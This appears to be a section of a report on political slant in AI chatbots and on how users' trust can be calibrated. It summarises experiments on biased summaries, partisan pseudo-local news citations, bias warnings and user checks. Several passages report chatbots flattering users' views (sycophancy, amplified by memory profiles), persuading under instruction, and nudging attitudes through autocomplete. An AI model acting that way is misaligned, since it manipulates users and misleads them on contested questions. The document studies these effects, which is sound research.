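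History offers a similar opportunity, because most people know little about most events. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Shu, Karell, Okura and Davidson with 1,912 Americans. Participants read short accounts of the 1919 Seattle General Strike and of 1968 student protests demanding more teaching about ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's version, and others read a summary GPT-4o wrote from a neutrally worded prompt. Participants then gave their views on strikes and on using school curricula to promote social justice.

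The summaries were factually accurate, but people who read GPT-4o's version expressed slightly more liberal views than people who read Wikipedia's. GPT-4o's readers averaged 3.57 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), and Wikipedia's readers averaged 3.47. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a liberal framing, readers of all political leanings moved to the left, while a conservative framing mainly moved people who were already conservative.

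A difference of 0.10 points is small, and it doesn't show which text was slanted. Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise, so GPT-4o may lean left, Wikipedia may lean right, or both may lean by different amounts. The experiment does show that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave readers with different opinions.

The researchers chose obscure events because people already have firm views about famous ones. Karell told Dolan that using the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect. Obscurity also makes slant harder to detect, because someone who has never heard of the Seattle strike can't tell whether a summary overemphasizes the workers' grievances or the disruption to the city.

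Such gaps can appear without anyone asking for them. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that fewer people read minority accounts because models favour common ones, and that safety training can stop a model from discussing sensitive subjects, including some that matter most to marginalised groups. This argument describes how models work and does not measure how often these effects occur. Users can see a refusal, but they cannot tell that a minority account is missing unless they already know it exists.

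### Partisan sources with local names

Even when an assistant names its source, the reader may be unable to judge it. In NewsGuard's September audit of election answers, all seven chatbots cited partisan sites made to look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown, the share of answers that did so ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Each percentage is based on only 24 answers, so Claude (50%) and Gemini (41.7%) differ by two answers. The prompts involved twelve such sites, so ordinary election questions might lead to them less often.

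In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the chatbot named in its text. Readers could tell little about a site's politics from its name. The Alaska Independent belongs to a left-leaning publisher, American Independent Media, while One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent is an unrelated local newspaper. Voters in other states could hardly be expected to know the difference, and many Alaskans might not either.

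The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap may reflect the supply of articles rather than a slant in the models. The effect on readers could be similar either way. The audit didn't test whether anyone believed the answers.

Journalists found the same weakness in a separate test a month later. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported for NPR that ChatGPT was citing sites of unknown origin that targeted important congressional races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

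NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. A reader could have discovered this by browsing the site, but CNTI's interviewees seldom opened links. Finding out who was behind the site would have been much harder, since NPR's reporters tried and failed.

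Foreign state media are easier to recognise, at least by name. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports a study in which four chatbots cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times, in 35% of answers about foreign policy. Someone who follows the news may know what RT is, but nobody could have that background knowledge about a website that appeared a few months before an election.

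Search engines have this problem as well. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test conducted with NewsGuard, found that chatbots failed less often than search results did, and that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. But a search engine shows a list of sites, and the reader chooses one. A chatbot combines several sites into one account in an even tone, so a campaign's claim and a reporter's finding can appear in consecutive sentences with nothing in the wording to distinguish them.

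## How trust could be brought into line with the evidence

Since people often miss slant, researchers have tried warning them about it. Most of these experiments measure whether a warning makes people harder to persuade. A warning should also leave trust in fair answers intact, because a user who learns to doubt fair answers along with slanted ones may end up worse informed than before.

### What calibrated trust means

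Engineers faced the problem of misplaced trust long before chatbots existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills showed distrust when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

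They also distinguish calibration from resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how well a person's trust separates good performance from bad. Someone who gives every assistant six out of ten has poor resolution, even if six is the right average. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A user with specific trust might rely on an assistant for translation but not for advice on a ballot measure, and would reconsider both judgments when the company released a new model.

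On a contested topic, users need to judge an assistant's accuracy and its even-handedness separately, and their judgment of even-handedness depends on which standard of neutrality they accept. A well-calibrated reader would believe the statements in the calm answer about rent caps but wouldn't assume that they covered the main arguments. If an assistant gave both sides equal space but invented a study for each, the same reader would trust the answer's balance but not its facts.

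Lower trust is not a success in itself. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers on contested topics, 80 fair and 20 slanted, and users accept 70% of each kind as impartial. They err when they dismiss a fair answer or accept a slanted one.

| | Fair answers dismissed | Slanted answers accepted | Total errors | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 24 | 14 | 38 | 70% |
| **Remedy that lowers acceptance of all answers to 40%** | 48 | 8 | 56 | 40% |
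| **Remedy that lowers acceptance of slanted answers only** | 24 | 8 | 32 | 64% |

The blanket remedy reduces trust the most and causes the most errors. If it lowers acceptance of every answer by a share *d*, then

change in errors = *d* × (fair answers − slanted answers)

With 80 fair answers and 20 slanted ones, blanket suspicion would cause 0.3 × (80 − 20), or 18, more errors. If those numbers were reversed, it would prevent 18 errors. Blanket suspicion therefore makes sense if most answers on a topic are slanted, or if being misled does much more harm than ignoring a fair answer.

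Distrustful people aren't necessarily better judges of what to trust. Lee and See cite research in which people inclined to trust others were better at predicting other people's trustworthiness. In one experiment on automation, the people who scored highest for complacency caught 53.4% of the machine's failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

### Telling people that ChatGPT is against their party

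*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment showing that a warning about political bias can make an AI model less persuasive. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant discussed one such belief with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to persuade participants of the economists' view without deceiving them.

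Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens, chosen at random:

- **Control:** a blank waiting screen.
- **Undirected warning:** a notice that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to balance them, without naming a direction.
- **Light party warning:** a statement that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side.
- **Heavy party warning:** a similar statement, plus facts linking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the other party, and a photo of Altman with one of its leaders.

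Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the control group, 0.93 after the light party warning and 0.86 after the heavy one. The heavy warning therefore cut persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). Among people who had agreed strongly with the belief, 34.4% of the control group reversed their view completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy warning. Both party warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the undirected one, so an accusation of hostility seems to affect people more than a general reminder to be careful.

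To find out how the heavy warning worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative or dismissive. People who had seen the heavy warning wrote more and argued more, with little evidence that they had become dismissive or lost interest. These participants were mostly defending a mistake, so the result is less encouraging than it would be in other settings, where a critical reader ought to argue with a biased source.

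The warning seems to have made people's trust match the model's accuracy less well, because they gave less weight to arguments that agreed with expert consensus. Its effect on how well trust matched the model's even-handedness is harder to judge. ChatGPT had been instructed to argue for one side, so participants had good reason not to treat its case as complete. But the warning gave them a different reason, that the model favoured the other party, and Democrats and Republicans received opposite versions of this warning about the same model.

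Both versions of the heavy warning were accurate. Altman had given $1 million to President Trump's inaugural fund and $200,000 to help re-elect President Biden, and participants read about whichever donation would bother them. This made the warning one-sided in much the same way as the calm rent answer. If ChatGPT leaned towards either party on these topics, at least one group learned to suspect a slant in the wrong direction.

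The economists' consensus can't fully settle one of the six statements, that the federal government should cut spending in hard times as a household does, because it is partly a judgment about values. But the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief fitted the participant's party, so people weren't just defending their party's policies.

The heavy warning also lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 SD and people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions by 0.20 SD. A politician who calls chatbots biased could therefore make supporters harder to correct on subjects the politician never mentioned. The experiment can't show whether the warning would also have protected people from false arguments, because ChatGPT argued only for the economists' view.

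### Warning people that AI can persuade

A warning about persuasion gives people something to watch for without suggesting that the assistant favours a party. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short paragraph warning people that language models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed denser housing with GPT-4.1. In another, 1,216 discussed one of fifteen political questions with Grok 4.5. The assistant usually argued against the participant's existing view.

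The warning reduced persuasion by 48.1% (margin of error 36.8% to 59.5%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by less than a point, which could easily have been due to chance.

Every assistant in both experiments had instructions to persuade, so this remedy may be less well targeted than it looks. Participants who learned to recognise a one-sided case would produce the same results as those who decided to ignore anything a chatbot wrote about politics. The stable trust in AI doesn't rule out the second possibility, because someone can trust AI with recipes and still dismiss a fair answer about housing. Orchinik and Rand say the aim should be to make people more discerning, rather than more sceptical in general.

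A follow-up experiment could add an assistant that gives balanced responses, again with and without the warning. The warning would improve discernment if it reduced the slanted assistant's influence more than the balanced one's.

Orchinik and Rand also tested a version of the warning that named the position the AI would argue for. It worked no better than the general paragraph, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Perhaps people responded more to being warned than to what the warning said. If so, a warning might affect them the same way before a fair conversation.

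In a related experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a label separately from a disclosure of purpose. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. Everyone used the same chatbot, but participants saw different notices.

| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
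|---|---|
| **None** | 12.6 |
| **A label identifying the chatbot as AI** | 13.1 |
| **The label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions** | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure users know this. The rule seems unlikely to improve anyone's judgment of slant, though it may be useful for other reasons.

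Disclosing an assistant's instructions has an advantage over a general warning. If the law required disclosure only when a company or campaign had told an assistant to take a side, users could identify some slanted answers by the notice, without having to judge the answers themselves. This depends on the deployer being honest, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

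A notice that discloses an assistant's instructions can't reveal a slant that comes from training, since there is no instruction to disclose. Users might even take the absence of a notice as proof of neutrality. The notice would probably also make a health agency's chatbot less persuasive when it openly argues for something true.

### Warnings that lower trust but not influence

Warning people that AI is unreliable can lower their trust in it without protecting them from its misinformation. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave Americans a misleading article generated with ChatGPT. It argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and invent facts.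 In both experiments, with 1,223 participants in total, the passage lowered general trust in AI-generated information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning.

People became more doubtful of AI but relied on the misleading claims almost as much as before, which is close to the worst outcome for calibration. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers may not have known enough economics to find the flaws. Suspicion can prompt readers to look for a missing argument without helping them identify it. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no effect on trust or influence.

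In the second experiment, some participants learned after reading the article that fact-checkers had found parts of it misleading, and they read a short summary of the criticisms. This correction reduced the article's influence, and combining it with the earlier passage left no detectable influence. The correction appeared to work better than the passage, but the difference wasn't significant in a direct comparison. Spearing and colleagues didn't test how the passage affected people's response to accurate AI-generated text.

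Warnings also failed to reduce the influence of a biased writing tool, whether people were warned before or after they wrote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI suggested how to finish their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people's views moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

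It isn't clear why a warning halved persuasion in conversation but had no effect here. People may find it easier to resist an opponent's argument than a sentence that continues their own writing. The suggestions influenced people more than the same text did when it was presented for reading. But even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, so adopting its words can't be the whole explanation.

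Results from a simpler task are more encouraging. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people in Spain classify images of tissue from imaginary patients with the help of a biased AI. Telling participants the AI was wrong 20% of the time made them follow fewer of its incorrect suggestions, and worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But people who used the AI after a warning still made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

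In that task, participants could check the AI's advice by seeing whether dark or light cells were more common. Readers of a political answer have no such picture to check it against. Background knowledge might partly replace one. GeekWire reports that people who knew more about AI were swayed less by the partisan chatbots that Fisher and colleagues tested, though other differences between people could explain this.

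### Changing the answers

Companies can also improve calibration by making the answers deserve the trust they already get, which doesn't require users to become better judges of slant. In the invented example, turning 15 of the 20 slanted answers into fair ones would reduce the errors from 38 to 32, the same result as the remedy that made users more discerning.

On questions of value, balanced default responses are the most direct way to bring trust into line with the evidence, and readers on both sides mostly approve of them. But companies may lose users by removing distortions. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI. Readers saw the AI-assisted writers as more opinionated and more competent, among other changes. Writers objected to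 many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them.

When the researchers used the data to train models that penalised the distortions, the distortions shrank, but users accepted less of the text. Other readers also trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI distorted more. The experiment tested help with writing, not answers to questions, but its results resemble Naveed and Fain's finding that people trusted the objective assistant less than the ordinary one. A company that trains its assistant only on what users prefer may reduce complaints but also undo the improvement.

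Disclosing sources can raise trust in an answer more than the evidence warrants. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that links and citations raised trust in AI search results even when they were incorrect or the AI had made them up. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that randomly chosen citations also raised trust. Trust was lower when participants checked the citations, which suggests that opening links helps users calibrate their trust more than seeing them does.

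A more useful disclosure would describe the source. If ChatGPT had noted beside its link to the Kalamazoo Beacon that nobody could establish who ran the site, readers would have had a reason to doubt that particular answer. The same note on every link would be another blanket warning. Companies could also state when an answer draws on a user's stored history and offer a version without it, so that the user could see any difference personalization made.

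Published tests could help users choose an assistant, but they may also raise trust for the wrong reason. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* describes an experiment in which people thought an AI fact-checking system was less biased when they read that it was more accurate. Adding "industry leading" to a description that said "97% accurate" also made people think the system was less biased. Neither accuracy nor an industry ranking shows that a system treats both sides fairly. A company that publishes an accuracy score may therefore gain a reputation for neutrality even though its test didn't measure neutrality.

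The companies' tests of political bias are more relevant, but the companies choose their own prompts and standards. Independent auditors could test the products people actually use, with web search, hidden instructions and memory active. CITP did part of this by sending questions through real users' accounts. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) warn that tests without such context may considerably underestimate sycophancy.

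An audit would support specific trust only if it reported results by topic and repeated the tests after major updates. Audits would also allow better warnings, since nobody can warn users about an assistant's slant on housing, for example, until someone has measured it.

### When a neutral manner raises trust by itself

Some of these remedies could make an assistant seem more neutral without making it more neutral. A company might add phrases such as "this is a complex issue" to the calm rent answer and still leave out the tenants. Such wording may partly explain why readers trusted answers more when Westwood and colleagues had instructed the models to be neutral.

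In the invented example, suppose a more careful tone raises acceptance of all answers from 70% to 85%. Users would dismiss 12 fair answers instead of 24 but accept 17 slanted ones instead of 14. Total errors would fall from 38 to 29, fewer than with any of the remedies above. A company could truthfully say that trust had become more accurate overall, even though more slanted answers would influence people without their noticing. If most of the answers were slanted, the same change in tone would also increase total errors.

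The objection is a good reason not to accept higher trust as proof of a better assistant. It is much weaker against a balanced default that adds the missing arguments, because adding them changes the content of the answer. An auditor can distinguish a change in content from a change in tone by ignoring the tone and counting the considerations an answer mentions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did.

### Checks a user can make

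**Reversing the question** gives the user a second answer to compare with the first. Someone who has asked "Why do rent caps fail?" can open a new chat, ask "Why do rent caps work?" and see which arguments appear in only one answer. The evidence for this check comes from tests of models rather than studies of people using it. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study tended to favour whichever side the user leaned towards, so reversing the question would probably have brought up different considerations.

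The check is better at revealing sycophancy than a fixed slant, because an assistant that leaves the tenants out of both answers would look consistent. A difference between the answers can also be legitimate, as in the paired-prompt tests.

**Leaving out one's own view** can avoid some sycophancy. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models news items based on 450 American policy dilemmas. They added a user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, both or neither. Either kind of information could shift a model's position, and the models that responded most to opinions weren't always the ones that responded most to descriptions of political type. Leaving out an opinion may therefore achieve little if the assistant already has information about the user's politics or can infer it.

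Telling the assistant to play a political moderate does little to keep a user's opinion or identity from influencing its answers. When Fu and colleagues assigned models a political persona, the models' starting position changed, but the user's opinion or identity then moved them about as far. If a question has to mention an opinion, attributing it to someone else may help. Jain and colleagues cite research in which models agreed more with beliefs stated in the first person than in the third.

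**Turning memory off** has more direct evidence behind it, though the benefit depends on the model. Jain and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then tested several models' personal advice with and without a memory profile based on those conversations. The profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1.

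In political explanations, the two models in the study reflected users' views more only when they had guessed those views correctly. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. CITP found only a small shift towards the user's party when ChatGPT's memory was on, so turning memory off probably won't change the answers much. But users lose little by turning it off for a single political question, and doing so also makes reversing the question a fairer test.

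**Looking up the source elsewhere**, known as lateral reading, means checking what others say about a website instead of judging it by its own pages. According to *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking*, teaching people to do this has helped them tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, while training them to recognise their own biases has had mixed results. Lateral reading would help with an unknown local news site, but it would not have exposed the one-sided social media assistant that Velez and colleagues built, because the assistant's sources were real and users would have had to search for harms themselves.

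**Remembering that assistants flatter** helps somewhat. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users talking to a chatbot, some of whom grow ever more certain of a false belief. This happened much less often, but still sometimes, to simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and learned from its replies how sycophantic it was. They easily recognised very sycophantic chatbots, which suggests that milder flattery may be harder to guard against.

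Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the study of biased writing suggestions, **writes down his own thoughts before using AI**. He told Science News that this at least ensures that the seed of the idea is his own. The study didn't test this habit, but it could also help users notice what an answer leaves out. A reader who had noted "tenants keep their homes" before asking about rent caps would have a good chance of noticing that the calm answer never mentioned it.
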